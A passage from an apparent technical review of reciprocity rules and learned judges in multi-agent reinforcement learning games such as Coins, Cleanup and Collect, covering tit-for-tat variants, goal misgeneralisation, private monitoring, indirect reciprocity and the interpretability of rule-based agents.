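| Apples the learner collected | 40 ± 40 | 100 ± 60 | 80 ± 29 |
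| Dirt the learner cleaned | 160 ± 40 | 160 ± 90 | 189 ± 22 |

The learner cleaned the most when its partner could punish, but the combined reward was highest when its partner never punished. The ranges overlap so much that five runs can't establish either difference. Morri and colleagues suggest that punishment helps less when the main difficulty is coordination than when the main difficulty is exploitation.

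The agent's behavior in its punishing phases is easier to see. Over a whole training run, the cooperative-only agent attempted about 11,000 ± 1,700 zaps against a copy of itself, while the switching agent attempted 60,000 ± 29,000 against a PPO learner. Only about a fifth of the switching agent's attempts hit. Switching can't explain the whole difference, because the cooperative-only agent also attempted more zaps against a PPO learner (31,000 ± 18,000).

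The punishing formula makes zapping attractive because zapping directly lowers the partner's reward. But a player who is out of action can't clean, so the punisher loses apples later. The written rule specifies only that the agent punishes for a fixed number of steps, so it would be the same if training had produced a policy that refused to clean or one that raced the partner to every apple.

### Puppets in Melting Pot

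Engineers can make a policy's name match its behaviour more closely by training the policy on a specific event. Agapiou and colleagues did this for Melting Pot, a collection of games for testing trained agents with unfamiliar partners. Some of the behaviour the researchers wanted from these partners was hard to specify with a single reward function, so they built what they call puppets.

A puppet is a neural network that receives a goal as an extra input. Each goal corresponds to an event in the game, such as cleaning the river. In training, the goal changes at random intervals and the network earns reward for following the current one. A short hand-written program then sets the trained network's goal, with instructions of the form "if this event happens, activate that behaviour".

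One puppet in Melting Pot's seven-player version of Cleanup cleans only if other players are cleaning. An ordinary reciprocator joins in when at least two others are cleaning, and a "suspicious" one when at least three are. The game records these events, so the program doesn't need a learned component to detect them. The networks are used only to get to the river and clean it.

This makes some of the behaviour predictable from the program alone, without examining a network. For example, suspicious reciprocators count each other's cleaning towards the threshold, so in a group of five they keep one another cleaning once cleaning has started, and visitors can stop contributing without being punished. However, the approach needs a recognisable event for each behaviour. Harvest has only approximate events of this kind, and the Pong Player's Dilemma has hardly any.

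The reciprocating test partners in Melting Pot's version of Coins follow equally explicit rules, although the paper doesn't identify them as puppets. If the tested agent takes three coins of the wrong colour within 150 steps, the "generous" partner collects coins of every colour for the next 150 steps. The "harsh" partner does the same for 100 steps after a single coin of the wrong colour.

A second version of each partner spends the first half of the punishment in a "spiteful" state, going for the tested agent's coins first even though this lowers its own reward. It spends the second half collecting coins of every colour. The generous partner and its spiteful version have the same trigger and total punishment length, so describing only those two properties would not distinguish them.

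### Goal misgeneralisation

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a policy does what its engineer intended throughout training but pursues a different goal in a new situation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a failure in which the agent is still capable of achieving the intended goal, but its behaviour fits another goal that also earned good rewards in training. This can happen even when the reward formula is entirely correct. An agent that merely gets stuck or moves aimlessly in the new situation has lost its skill, which is a different failure.

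The best-known case comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained an agent in CoinRun, a game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put it elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end, avoiding the obstacles as skilfully as before. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

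Cooperative policies could fail in the same way. Once both players in a Coins training run cooperate, each heads only for coins of its own color. A policy of taking one's own coins would then score about the same as a policy of taking any coin the partner isn't heading for. But the second policy would give up the agent's own coins to a partner that went after them, and it would take the coins of a partner that stood still, which a judge would reasonably call defection. Nobody has shown that trained Coins agents behave like this, but their scores when playing each other couldn't rule it out.

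Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, which changed from game to game. In training, it played beside an expert that knew the order, and it learned to follow that partner. The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following and did worse than it would have by standing still, even though its input included the points it lost for each wrong sphere.

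Training had rewarded the agent only for visiting the right spheres, but all its partners had been worth following. Similarly, a cooperative policy trained only with cooperators has no experience with cheaters. The written rule limits the damage by switching to the punishing policy, but only after the judge has detected enough cheating.

The judge may also have learned a different goal from the policy. Langosco and colleagues found such a mismatch in CoinRun when they made the wall at the end of the level passable. The value network gave its highest estimates when the agent was at the wall, but the agent kept going through the wall all 114 times it got there. The policy had learned to move right, while the value network from the same training run had learned to give high estimates at the wall, and neither had learned to seek the coin. An agent that cooperates through one network and judges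 its partner with another could likewise apply a standard that it doesn't follow itself.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, examined how the order of training affects an agent's goals. They trained agents to find an object of a certain shape and colour in a maze, then retrained most of them to find a different object. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, some with shapes and colours it had never seen, and recorded which object it reached first.

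The choices were consistent enough that a single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of pairs held back for testing. Preferences from the first stage often persisted through the second, even for features the second goal lacked. If the same holds in social dilemmas, an engineer who retrains a cooperative network to punish, in order to save computation, may get a punisher that still partly cooperates.

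*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares two training objectives. The first is to maximise the average reward. The second is to minimise expected regret, the gap between the agent's result and the best possible one, in the situation where that gap is largest. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately achieves the first objective, but not when it approximately achieves the second. In grid-world experiments, regret-based training methods were more robust than the standard method, though they didn't always find a policy that met the second objective.

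## How mistakes by the learned judge change what the rule does

Researchers can measure the effect of a learned judge's mistakes by running the same written rule twice, once with correct information about the partners and once with the judge's estimates. *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (Le Gléau, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2022) did this with a version of tit-for-tat for four players. With correct information, the rule protected the agent from defectors and gave its partners a reason to cooperate, but it did neither with the judge's estimates.

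### Supplied and detected cooperation in the Collect game

In Collect, each player moves around its own room, where coins appear. A player gets 2 points whenever anyone picks up a coin of its colour, and loses 1 point for picking up a coin of another colour. In the two versions that Le Gléau and colleagues tested, each room holds only coins of one other player's colour. A cooperator picks up these coins for the other player, losing 1 point for each, while a defector leaves them alone. In the bilateral version, the players form two pairs whose members can help each other. In the circular version, each player can help only the next one around a ring, so nobody can directly repay the player who helped it.

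Ordinary tit-for-tat works in the bilateral game but not in the circular one, where four copies of it earned a combined 5.8 points per 100 steps. The graph-based rule records how much each player helps each of the others, on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent using this rule offers less to players who give less than they receive, and it looks for loops through which its own help comes back to it. The rule's output is the probability that the agent uses a trained helping policy for the next five steps.

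In some runs, the program gave the agent the true graph of who was helping whom. In others, the agent had to detect cooperation from its learned Q values. The table gives the results in points per 100 steps and includes an unconditional cooperator for comparison.

| | Incentive to cooperate | Safety | Combined reward of four copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral, cooperation supplied | 14.5 | −0.4 | 62.8 |
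| Bilateral, cooperation detected | −7.7 | −13.2 | 59.9 |
| Circular, cooperation supplied | 14.5 | 0.3 | 64.9 |
| Circular, cooperation detected | −16.0 | −14.1 | 57.9 |
| Always cooperate, either version | −17.8 | −15.2 | 67.8 |

A player loses 1 point for each coin it fetches, so a safety score of −13.2 means that the agent with the learned judge fetched about 13 coins per 100 steps for players who gave nothing back. An unconditional cooperator fetched about 15, and the agent with supplied information fetched fewer than one. The written rule was the same in both conditions, but with the learned judge the agent came close to cooperating unconditionally.

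The incentive to cooperate changed sign for the same reason. In the bilateral game, a partner loses 1 point for each coin it fetches and gains 2 for each coin the agent fetches in return. The partner therefore gains by helping only if it gets more than one extra coin from the agent for every two it fetches. An agent that helps defectors almost as much as cooperators can't provide that many extra coins.

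The combined reward fell by 5 per cent in the bilateral game, which is within the variation between runs, and by 11 per cent in the circular game. A researcher who tested the agent only with copies of itself could easily have missed the problem, because a judge that overlooks defection does little harm when no agent defects.

Each of the supplied and detected results comes from only three runs of 500 steps, but detection lowered safety and the incentive to cooperate by 13 to 31 points, and the reported variation was never more than about 6. The paper's main comparison, over five runs, gives the agent an incentive score of 16.8 in the bilateral game and 18.8 in the circular one, with safety close to zero in both. The paper does not specify whether the agent received the graph or detected it, but these scores are close to the supplied results and far from the detected ones, so they almost certainly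 show how well the rule works without the learned judge.

### Why defectors looked cooperative

Le Gléau and colleagues acknowledge that their agent struggles to detect cooperation, but they don't explain why. The formula it uses may be partly to blame:

cooperation = (Q_help(s, a) − Q_self(s, a)) / (V_help(s) − V_self(s))

Here s is the state and a is the partner's action. Q_help and V_help come from a policy trained on the partner's reward plus the reward of the player it can help, while Q_self and V_self come from a policy trained on the partner's reward alone. The agent replaces negative results with zero.

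As an invented example, suppose the coins a partner could fetch are worth 5 points to the two players together, none of them benefits the partner, and the discount is 0.9. If the partner stands still, Q_help is calculated as if the partner will start helping on the next step. The 5 points arrive one step late, so they are worth 4.5, and the formula gives 4.5 / 5 = 0.9. A partner that stands still for the whole game is therefore rated 90 per cent cooperative at every step, even if all the learned values are exact.

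The safety scores fit this explanation. The agent lost 87 per cent as much to defectors as an unconditional cooperator in the bilateral game, and 93 per cent as much in the circular game, roughly as expected if it rated defectors at around 0.9 and cooperated accordingly. Errors in the networks may also have contributed, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

The agent also averages its readings, giving the latest one a weight of 0.1. An average of many readings of 0.9 is still 0.9, so a small shortfall never grows, however often it recurs. A running total like the one in approximate Markov tit-for-tat would add up the shortfalls and eventually trigger a punishment, but it would also add up the judge's mistakes.

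### Tit-for-tat with random errors

Even rare mistakes by the judge cause trouble for tit-for-tat. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one misreads the other's move as a defection. That player defects in the next round, the other copies the defection in the round after, and they keep taking turns defecting. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review, describes this as a deadlock that the players have no real hope of escaping. Only another mistake can end the alternation, and it may lead to mutual defection instead of cooperation.

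Let e be the chance that a player misreads its partner's last move, and p the chance that this move was cooperative. The player cooperates next if it reads a cooperative move correctly or misreads a defection, so

next p = (1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p)

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

next p − 1/2 = (1 − 2e) × (p − 1/2)

The gap between p and one half therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e in every round. Since both players start by cooperating, the gap begins at one half, and after t rounds

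p = 1/2 + 1/2 × (1 − 2e)^t

With an error rate of 1 per cent, the chance of cooperation after 50 rounds is 1/2 + 1/2 × 0.98^50, or about 68 per cent. After 200 rounds it is 51 per cent. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the decline about ten times slower, but cooperation still eventually falls to 50 per cent. All four combinations of moves are then equally likely, and with Axelrod's payoffs each player averages 2.25 points per round, as if both moved at random.

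The usual repair is generous tit-for-tat, which sometimes cooperates after a defection. Let g be the chance that it forgives and d the long-run share of moves that are defections. A player reads its partner's move as a defection with probability e + (1 − 2e) × d, and then defects with probability 1 − g. In the long run, d must satisfy

d = (1 − g) × (e + (1 − 2e) × d)

which gives

d = (1 − g) × e / (1 − (1 − g) × (1 − 2e))

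If g is one third and e is 1 per cent, d is 0.0067 / 0.3467, or 1.9 per cent, so the players cooperate about 98 per cent of the time. At an error rate of 10 per cent, d is 0.0667 / 0.4667, or 14 per cent, and they cooperate about 86 per cent of the time. A false alarm now leads to a defection only two times in three, and each defection leads to another with the same probability. Each false alarm therefore causes two defections on average, so the share of defections is about twice the error rate when errors are rare.

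Forgiving more often would raise these figures, but it would also invite cheating. With Axelrod's payoffs, a single defection gains 2 points. If the partner retaliates in the next round and the defector has gone back to cooperating, the defector loses 3. To deter defection, the partner must therefore retaliate at least two times in three, even if the defector is very patient. Deterring a less patient defector requires more frequent retaliation. The same 2-to-3 ratio appears in Garrido-Merchán's calculation of how much players must value the next round for ordinary tit-for-tat to work. Forgiving one time in three also reduces the generous player's own average against a partner that always defects, from 1 point to 0.67.

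Win-stay, lose-shift recovers from mistakes without forgiving at random. It cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects if they made different ones. When both players use it, a single mistaken defection leads them both to defect once and then return to cooperation. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, analysed agents that learn while playing a repeated game in which the partner gains more from help than the helper loses by giving it. They found that win-stay, lose-shift was stable if the agents cared enough about the future, and that it coped with random exploratory moves better than Grim. Tit-for-tat was not stable, because a patient partner does better by always cooperating. When the agents learned which of many strategies to use, they moved from always defecting to tit-for-tat, and then to generous tit-for-tat.

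Under approximate Markov tit-for-tat, a mistake can also pass back and forth between agents, but in blocks of steps. In an invented example, agent A wrongly punishes agent B for 21 steps, and 10 steps of hostile play are enough to push a running total above the threshold. B starts its own 21-step punishment at step 11 and stops after step 31. A goes back to cooperating at step 22, faces 10 steps of hostile play from B, and starts a second punishment at step 32. Neither agent can recognise that the other is retaliating.

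In practice, the debits vary, so sooner or later one total will stay below the threshold and the exchange will stop. Lerer and Peysakhovich's agents lost few points in Coins against copies of themselves, so false alarms must have been rare or the exchanges short. But when an exchange stops, the agent keeps its running total, so its next false alarm will take less to trigger.

### Errors that repeat

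The calculation for generous tit-for-tat assumes that errors are independent. If they are, the reading after a false alarm is very likely to be right, so a player that forgives has a good chance of restoring cooperation. But a trained network tends to repeat its errors in the same positions, so forgiving the partner only postpones the next false alarm.

In the extreme case, one player's judge classifies everything its partner does as defection. If that player forgives a third of the defections it perceives, it cooperates in one round out of three. The partner, which judges correctly, reciprocates that cooperation and forgives a third of the defections, so it cooperates about 56 per cent of the time. Each player defects only in response to what it perceives as defection, and playing longer doesn't raise either player's rate of cooperation.

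An average error rate can't show whether a judge has this problem. Suppose a judge always fails in one position out of a hundred and never fails elsewhere. A tester who samples positions evenly will measure an error rate of 1 per cent. But if a cooperative partner's usual route passes through that position on one step in five, the judge will be wrong about that partner 20 per cent of the time. Another partner may never enter that position, and so never be misjudged.

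Missed defections do more harm when the judge consistently misses them in the same situation. If it misses one theft in a hundred at random, it still catches enough that a partner won't benefit from stealing. If it misses every theft in a particular position, a partner can steal there for the rest of the game without being punished. A partner that learns during play is likely to find such a position.

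### Bias and noise in a running total

A running total turns errors that are individually too small to matter into a verdict. Two invented cases show how quickly this can happen.

Suppose a learned debit network overestimates by 0.01 points the value of every move that the cooperative policy would not have made. With a threshold of 1 point, the agent will punish an innocent partner after about 100 such moves. If the partner departs from the cooperative policy on one step in ten, the agent will raise a false alarm roughly every 1,000 steps.

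Random errors of the same size would do far less damage. After 100 steps, a constant error of 0.01 adds up to 1, while the sum of independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 has a standard deviation of only 0.1. That standard deviation would take 10,000 steps to reach 1.

A bias in the other direction protects cheats. If the network underestimates each of those moves by 0.01, 100 harmless moves give the partner a credit of 1 point, which in Coins would cancel the debit for one theft. Morri and colleagues keep their total from falling below zero, which prevents this but also discards the negative errors that would have offset later positive ones.

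In the second case, the judge has no bias and the partner does nothing wrong, but each step adds a random error to a total that cannot fall below zero. The agent punishes when the total reaches ten times the standard deviation of a single error. This happens after roughly 100 steps on average (closer to 125 allowing for the fact that the total moves in jumps), even though a single error that large would practically never occur. The spread of a random total grows with the square root of the number of steps, so the time it takes to reach a threshold grows with the square of the threshold. Doubling the threshold would therefore make false alarms about four times rarer, but the agent would also tolerate twice as much real cheating.

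This can happen with Morri and colleagues' agent even if its learned values are exact. The agent compares a partner with the average for its own cooperative policy. If that policy varies between better and worse moves, a partner following it exactly will score above the average on some steps and below it on others. These differences average zero, but because their running total can't fall below a floor, it will eventually cross any fixed threshold. The strong results in the prisoner's dilemma don't test this, because a cooperative policy there nearly always makes the same move.

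Morri and colleagues' total is a version of CUSUM, a statistical test for detecting that a process has changed. The test usually subtracts a small allowance at every step so that the total tends to return to zero when there is only noise, but their formula has no allowance. Subtracting half a standard deviation per step would raise the average time to a false alarm in the second case from about 125 steps to about 140,000, according to a standard approximation. But a partner could then cheat indefinitely as long as it took less than the allowance per step.

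### Two judges looking at the same act

When both players have learned judges, it matters whether the judges agree as well as whether each is accurate. If their networks come from separate training runs, one agent may classify the other's move as cheating while the other does not, even though both see the same screen. The first agent then punishes the second, which treats the punishment as an unprovoked attack.

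Economists call a related problem private monitoring. Under public monitoring, all players receive the same signal about what happened, so even if it is wrong, they all know when a punishment is due. Under private monitoring, each player receives its own signal and can't see anyone else's. Kandori (2002) reviews early work on these games in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* and explains that they are much harder to analyse because the players have no common information. In the standard examples, the actions are hidden, as when firms cut prices in secret, but with learned judges the verdicts can be private even when every action is visible.

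Wolitzky (2024), in *Topics in Repeated Games*, uses a two-round game to show the difficulty. The first round is a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 2 points each, two defectors get nothing, and if only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. In the second round, each player chooses "good" or "bad". They get 3 points each if both choose good, 1 each if both choose bad, and nothing if their choices differ.

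If both players can see what happened, they can agree to choose good after mutual cooperation and bad after anything else. Defecting then gains 1 point in the first round and loses 2 in the second, so both cooperate. Now suppose each player instead gets a private signal about the first round, and the errors in the two signals are independent. If both planned to cooperate and one player receives a signal of defection, that signal is probably wrong. The other player probably received a correct signal and will choose good, so the first player should ignore its own signal and choose good too. But if both players ignore their signals, nobody punishes defection, and both will defect in the first round.

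This happens at any error rate above zero. Wolitzky proves that both players defect in the first round of every strict equilibrium, meaning one in which any player who changed its plan would do worse. If the players' errors are highly correlated, though, a player who sees a bad signal can expect the other to have seen one too, so choosing bad is sensible and the threat works again. Players can also escape the problem by randomising, or by using strategies that make the partner indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Later work used such strategies to show that cooperation is possible under very general kinds of private monitoring, though Wolitzky notes that it is debatable how realistic these strategies are.

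The theorem doesn't directly predict what agents with hard-coded rules will do, because approximate Markov tit-for-tat punishes when its running total crosses the threshold, whether or not punishing is in its interest at that moment. But it still matters whether the judges' errors are correlated. Two agents with copies of the same judge will make the same mistakes about the same acts. Each could in principle run the judge on its own moves, see that a punishment is coming and accept it without retaliating. With separately trained judges, this would work only where the two agree, so a pair of slightly less accurate judges that share their errors could sustain more cooperation than a more accurate pair that don't. Testing an agent against copies of itself will tend to hide the effects of disagreement between judges.

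### How disagreements spread in a group

In larger groups, disagreements can spread from one player's reputation to another's. Research on indirect reciprocity, in which people help those who have helped others, has studied this in detail. In each round of the usual model, one player decides whether to give up some of their own payoff to help another, and observers then judge that player good or bad. Earlier work had identified eight norms that sustain cooperation if everyone shares the same verdicts. In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) tested what happens to these norms when each player judges privately and sometimes makes mistakes.

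Under Stern Judging, one of the eight, an observer approves of players who help good players or refuse to help bad ones, and condemns players who do the reverse. Suppose two observers disagree about whether a player who needs help is good, and another player helps. The observer who thinks the recipient is good approves of the helper, and the other condemns the helper, though both saw the act correctly. The observers now disagree about two players, and they will also judge future dealings with the helper differently.

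The full analysis is in Schmid's 2021 doctoral thesis, *Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information*. Its simulations mixed 30 followers of a norm with 30 unconditional cooperators and 30 unconditional defectors, and each observer misread 5 per cent of acts. Followers of the Stern Judging norm came to judge about half the players in each group good, so their judgements were no better than chance. Another norm, Consistent Standing, did best in competition with cooperators and defectors. But even when everyone followed it, cooperation fell below 70 per cent once the error rate exceeded 5 per cent.

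Schmid also considers a population in which everyone follows the same norm and has a good opinion of everyone else, except that one player thinks badly of one other. Even without further errors, only four of the eight norms are certain to restore full agreement. Under the other four, this single disagreement can permanently split the population into two groups that each consider the other bad.

Forgiveness is less useful here than in tit-for-tat, and one form of it makes matters worse. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (Schmid, Shati and colleagues, 2021) compares players who sometimes judge a bad player to be good with players who sometimes help a player they still judge bad. The table gives the results for one of the eight norms, with the same 5 per cent error rate.

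| | Followers who consider each other bad | Defectors whom followers consider good |
|---|---|---|
| No forgiveness | 11.6% | 7.5% |
| Forgiving verdicts | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| Forgiving actions | 10.9% | 7.4% |

Without forgiveness, followers condemn each other more than twice as often as they misread an act, because early disagreements cause later ones. A player that privately forgives someone in its verdict creates another disagreement with everyone who did not. Forgiving through actions avoids this, since everyone can see the help, but the benefit is small. An engineer who wants a multi-player agent to be more lenient would therefore do better to change how it responds than to add random leniency to its judge.

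These norms depend heavily on shared verdicts, and much of the theory still assumes that verdicts are shared. In *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026) searched more than a million combinations of norms and strategies, but assumed that everyone adopts the verdict of a single observer.

Replacing the labels "good" and "bad" with a numerical score helps when judgments are private. In the version Schmid describes, each observer adds to or subtracts from a player's score and considers the player good if the score is above a threshold. One misread act then seldom changes the verdict, and four of the eight norms sustain high cooperation even with a lot of noise. The running totals in approximate Markov tit-for-tat and similar agents protect against isolated mistakes in the same way. But the observers in these simulations err independently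 from one act to the next, while a network that misjudges a partner's habit adds the same error to the score each time.

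## Whether the written rule still makes the agent understandable

The same written rule gave partners a reason to cooperate when Le Gléau and colleagues supplied it with the facts, but a reason to defect when a learned judge estimated those facts. Someone who read only the rule could not have told the two agents apart. Yet researchers present the readable rule as an advantage of these designs. Lerer and Peysakhovich describe approximate Markov tit-for-tat as easy to explain, and list being simple to understand among its virtues, along with being nice, provocable and forgiving. Whether they are right depends on who is trying to understand the agent and why.

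### Partners, auditors and designers

An agent's legibility is how well someone can tell from its description what it will do and why. The description includes the written rule, its settings and a statement of what each network is for. It leaves out the networks' internal numbers, which people can't interpret even when they can see them.

A partner needs to know which conduct keeps the agent cooperating and which brings punishment, but not how the agent works this out. In Coins, "leave my coins alone" is nearly all a partner needs to know. An auditor, who decides whether the agent is fit for use, must predict what it will do with partners and in situations that nobody has tried. A designer has to find the fault after something has gone wrong, but can start from a known event and inspect any part of the agent.

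An agent can be understandable to its designer but not to its partner. Grim's simple rule would badly mislead a partner who took it at face value, but a designer could find the cause in minutes by looking up the first step where the partner's move differed from the expected one.

### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argues that "interpretable" covers several ideas, so anyone who calls a model interpretable should say which one they mean. He distinguishes three kinds of transparency, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by them.

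A model is simulatable if a person can take its inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The rule in approximate Markov tit-for-tat is simulatable once someone supplies the debit, since the rest is mostly adding, comparing and counting down. The agent as a whole is not, because calculating the debit takes too many steps to do by hand. Suppose, for illustration, that it runs 100 simulations with the partner's actual move and 100 with the cooperative one, each 20 steps long. Both players need a move at every step, so a single debit takes about 8,000 runs of a policy network. Working out the length of a punishment takes additional simulations.

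Lipton adds that rules are not automatically simulatable, since a long enough list of them could be harder to follow than a compact neural network. The rule here is easier to follow because it is short.

Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. This excludes models that apply simple formulas to heavily engineered or anonymous inputs. The debit is a borderline case. Both it and the threshold have a clear meaning in points, but the size of the debit also depends on how well the agent's own cooperative policy plays, which a reader would not guess from the name. Lipton describes a similar problem in simple statistical models, where vaccination can appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes age and immune deficiency. Wang and colleagues' cooperation degree is harder to interpret than the debit because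 it ranks partners without measuring a specific quantity.

Algorithmic transparency concerns what can be proved about training. For a linear model, one can prove that training will reach a single best solution. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that training two players on their combined reward is like training one agent that controls both, so it has the standard convergence guarantees that selfish self-play lacks. However, those guarantees do not generally extend to deep networks, and even an optimal solution may not be unique. In Cleanup, for example, several divisions of labour can earn the same total reward.

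The rule therefore has all the transparency one could ask for, while the agent has some decomposability and little of the other two.

### The argument against relying on the rule

The case against treating the rule as an explanation of the agent has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To understand a conditional rule, one has to know when its condition holds.
2. In these agents, a network decides whether the condition holds.
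3. Nobody can say in advance what the network will decide.
4. Therefore the rule does not tell us what the agent will do.

The first premise confuses knowing what a condition means with knowing which cases meet it. Someone who has never inspected a bridge can understand the instruction "if the bridge is unsafe, close it". They know its purpose and what should follow an inspector's verdict, but they can't predict which bridges will close. The premise therefore holds for an auditor, who has to make such predictions, but less well for other readers.

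Some predictions also follow from the rule whatever the network decides. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat opens by cooperating and returns to cooperation after each punishment. In the version that uses rollouts, no error in the estimated values can count against a partner who always does what the cooperative policy would have done. But a partner can learn which actions those are only from the network, so a partner who has read about this guarantee still doesn't know how to act to benefit from it.

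The second premise is true to different degrees across these systems. Melting Pot's puppets respond to events the game records, so no network judges anything. In approximate Markov tit-for-tat, the simulator applies the real rules of the game and the networks only choose the moves. In Wang and colleagues' agent, a network produces the whole judgment. The premise also understates the problem, because networks carry out the response as well. An auditor who knew every judgment would still not know whether "punish" meant grabbing coins or leaving one on the board so that nobody could earn anything.

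The third premise is false as it stands. A trained network is a fixed calculation, and anyone who has a copy can feed it a position and see the output. In a game as small as Coins, an auditor could list a learned debit network's output for every combination of position and move. In Pong, an auditor could check only a sample. But nobody can work out the outputs in either game from the statement that the network estimates the partner's gain.

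With that correction, the argument shows only that we cannot predict what the agent will do from the rule alone. We might be able to predict it from the rule together with enough knowledge of the networks. This weaker conclusion still matters because what the rule leaves out can determine whether an agent gains by cheating, as it did in Le Gléau and colleagues' experiment.

### Human judgement in human rules

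People live with rules of this kind all the time. Drivers understand the duty to take "reasonable care", even though it does not list the acts it forbids and a court may decide only after an accident whether a driver met it. No one can step through the calculations in a judge's head either, and Lipton remarks that humans have none of his three kinds of transparency. Most of the law relies on such judges and people can still understand it, so relying on an opaque judge does not make a rule unintelligible.

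This is a good answer to anyone who demands simulatability. But drivers can follow the duty because their experience of roads is similar to that of judges, not because of how the duty is worded. A driver can predict most verdicts by asking what they would think. Earlier cases reduce the remaining doubt, courts give reasons, and the loser can often appeal.

A learned judge may have none of this in common with its partners. Lipton argues that we lose little by trusting a model with decisions if it goes wrong mainly where people do, but that a human supervisor is still useful if it fails on cases people find easy. The debit network trained only on cooperators is the second kind of model, since it may value a stolen coin at nothing, a mistake no human spectator of the game would make. So the comparison with human rules holds as far as the network's errors resemble ours, and we would need experiments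 to find out how far they do.

Lipton also suggests that a useful explanation should make falsifiable claims and give the person affected a way to contest them. The debit meets this standard fairly well, because a partner told "You gained about one point by taking that coin" could dispute it by pointing out, for example, that the coin was its own. A cooperation degree of 0.3 doesn't give the partner a claim to dispute.

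### A partner that learns from the agent's responses

A partner does not have to read the rule if it can learn from how the agent responds. Lerer and Peysakhovich tested this in Coins by fixing one player's strategy and training the other from scratch to maximise its own reward. The learner received no description of its partner.

Learners paired with an unconditional cooperator learned to exploit it. Learners paired with a defector also learned to grab coins, though much more slowly, because the trained defector was so quick that a beginner had little chance to collect any. Learners paired with approximate Markov tit-for-tat came to cooperate, and both players earned more than they would have if the fixed player had been greedy.

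Lerer and Peysakhovich tried to repeat the experiment in the Pong Player's Dilemma and could not. In that game, punishment deters only a learner that gives a lot of weight to distant rewards, and their training method was unstable with such learners. The result therefore comes from one game, in which cheating is a visible event and is rewarded immediately, although the failure to repeat it is not evidence against the rule.

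Eccles and colleagues also build Axelrod's demand for clarity into their design. They take it to mean that, when a partner learns by trial and error, the agent must respond within the same game, because the partner would learn nothing from a response that came games later. The learning partners, which they call innovators, did adapt to the reciprocating agents. But when the researchers removed those agents and continued training, the innovator returned to free-riding, so it had learned to cooperate only with those particular partners.

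These results support the modest claim that a partner needs consistent responses but not an explanation. They don't show that those responses must come from a written rule. Zhou and colleagues trained a selfish learner in Coins alongside a Reciprocator, which has no written threshold, countdown or switch between policies, and that learner too came to take mostly coins of its own colour. The learner was responding to the agent's conduct, and would have done the same if nobody could read the rule.

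Learning from responses also takes many games, but Lerer and Peysakhovich designed their agent to play an unknown partner once, so the partner has to rely on a description. A short description is enough in Coins, but in Pong, a partner told "don't gain by departing from cooperative play" would not know how hard it may hit the ball. A partner with a different standard of fairness, like those in Stastny and colleagues' experiments, could follow the description in good faith and still be punished.

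### Keeping a record of the judge

The designer gains most from a separate judge. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat stores the latest debit, the running total and the countdown as three numbers, which a program can save at every step.

A designer needs only a few recorded numbers to work out which component to check. Suppose the agent starts taking its partner's coins at step 400. If the record shows a debit of about 1 when the partner took a coin of the agent's colour, the agent was right to punish. If it shows a hundred debits of 0.01 for harmless steps across an empty board, the value estimates are biased. If the countdown was at zero throughout, the agent was not punishing anyone, and its cooperative policy is at fault.

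A single network that turns images into moves may not compute any number that corresponds to the debit. A designer would first have to find out whether it does, and where in the network.

This advantage depends on the recorded numbers measuring what their labels describe. Research on two other kinds of system that apply readable reasoning to learned concepts has found that the numbers often do not match their labels.

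### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

In a concept bottleneck model, a network first estimates named concepts, such as whether the bird in a photograph has a red wing or a hooked beak. A second part then predicts the species from those estimates. The advantage is that a person can read the estimates and correct any that are wrong.

Leakage occurs when the estimate of a concept carries information about the answer, or about other concepts, that the true concept would not carry. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage about the answer as

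leakage = I(estimate, answer) / H(answer) − I(true concept, answer) / H(answer)

and count negative results as zero. H is the uncertainty about the answer, and I is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

One of their test problems has two yes-or-no concepts, and the answer is "yes" if either is true. A model could give the first concept a score of 0.1 when both concepts are false, 0.4 when only the second is true, and 0.9 whenever the first is true (the scores are invented). If scores above 0.5 count as "true", the model always gets the first concept right. But the second part of the model can also get every answer right from this score alone, by checking whether it is above 0.2.

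If the two concepts are independent and each is true half the time, knowing whether the first is true removes about 38 per cent of the uncertainty about the answer. Knowing the score removes all of it, so the leakage is about 0.62.

Suppose only the second concept is true, but the model gives the first a score of 0.4. If a user corrects that score to 0, which is an intended use of the model, its answer changes from right to wrong.

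Parisini and colleagues found pairs of models that had nearly the same scores on the usual accuracy measures but behaved very differently when their concept estimates were corrected. In one pair, the models identified concepts with 99.3 and 99.5 per cent accuracy and gave the right answer 99.0 and 99.1 per cent of the time. The researchers replaced every estimate with the true concept and compared each model with a second stage trained on true concepts from the start. One model matched it, while the other fell short by 30 percentage points. In another pair, both models identified every concept correctly, and the shortfalls were 0 and 67 points.

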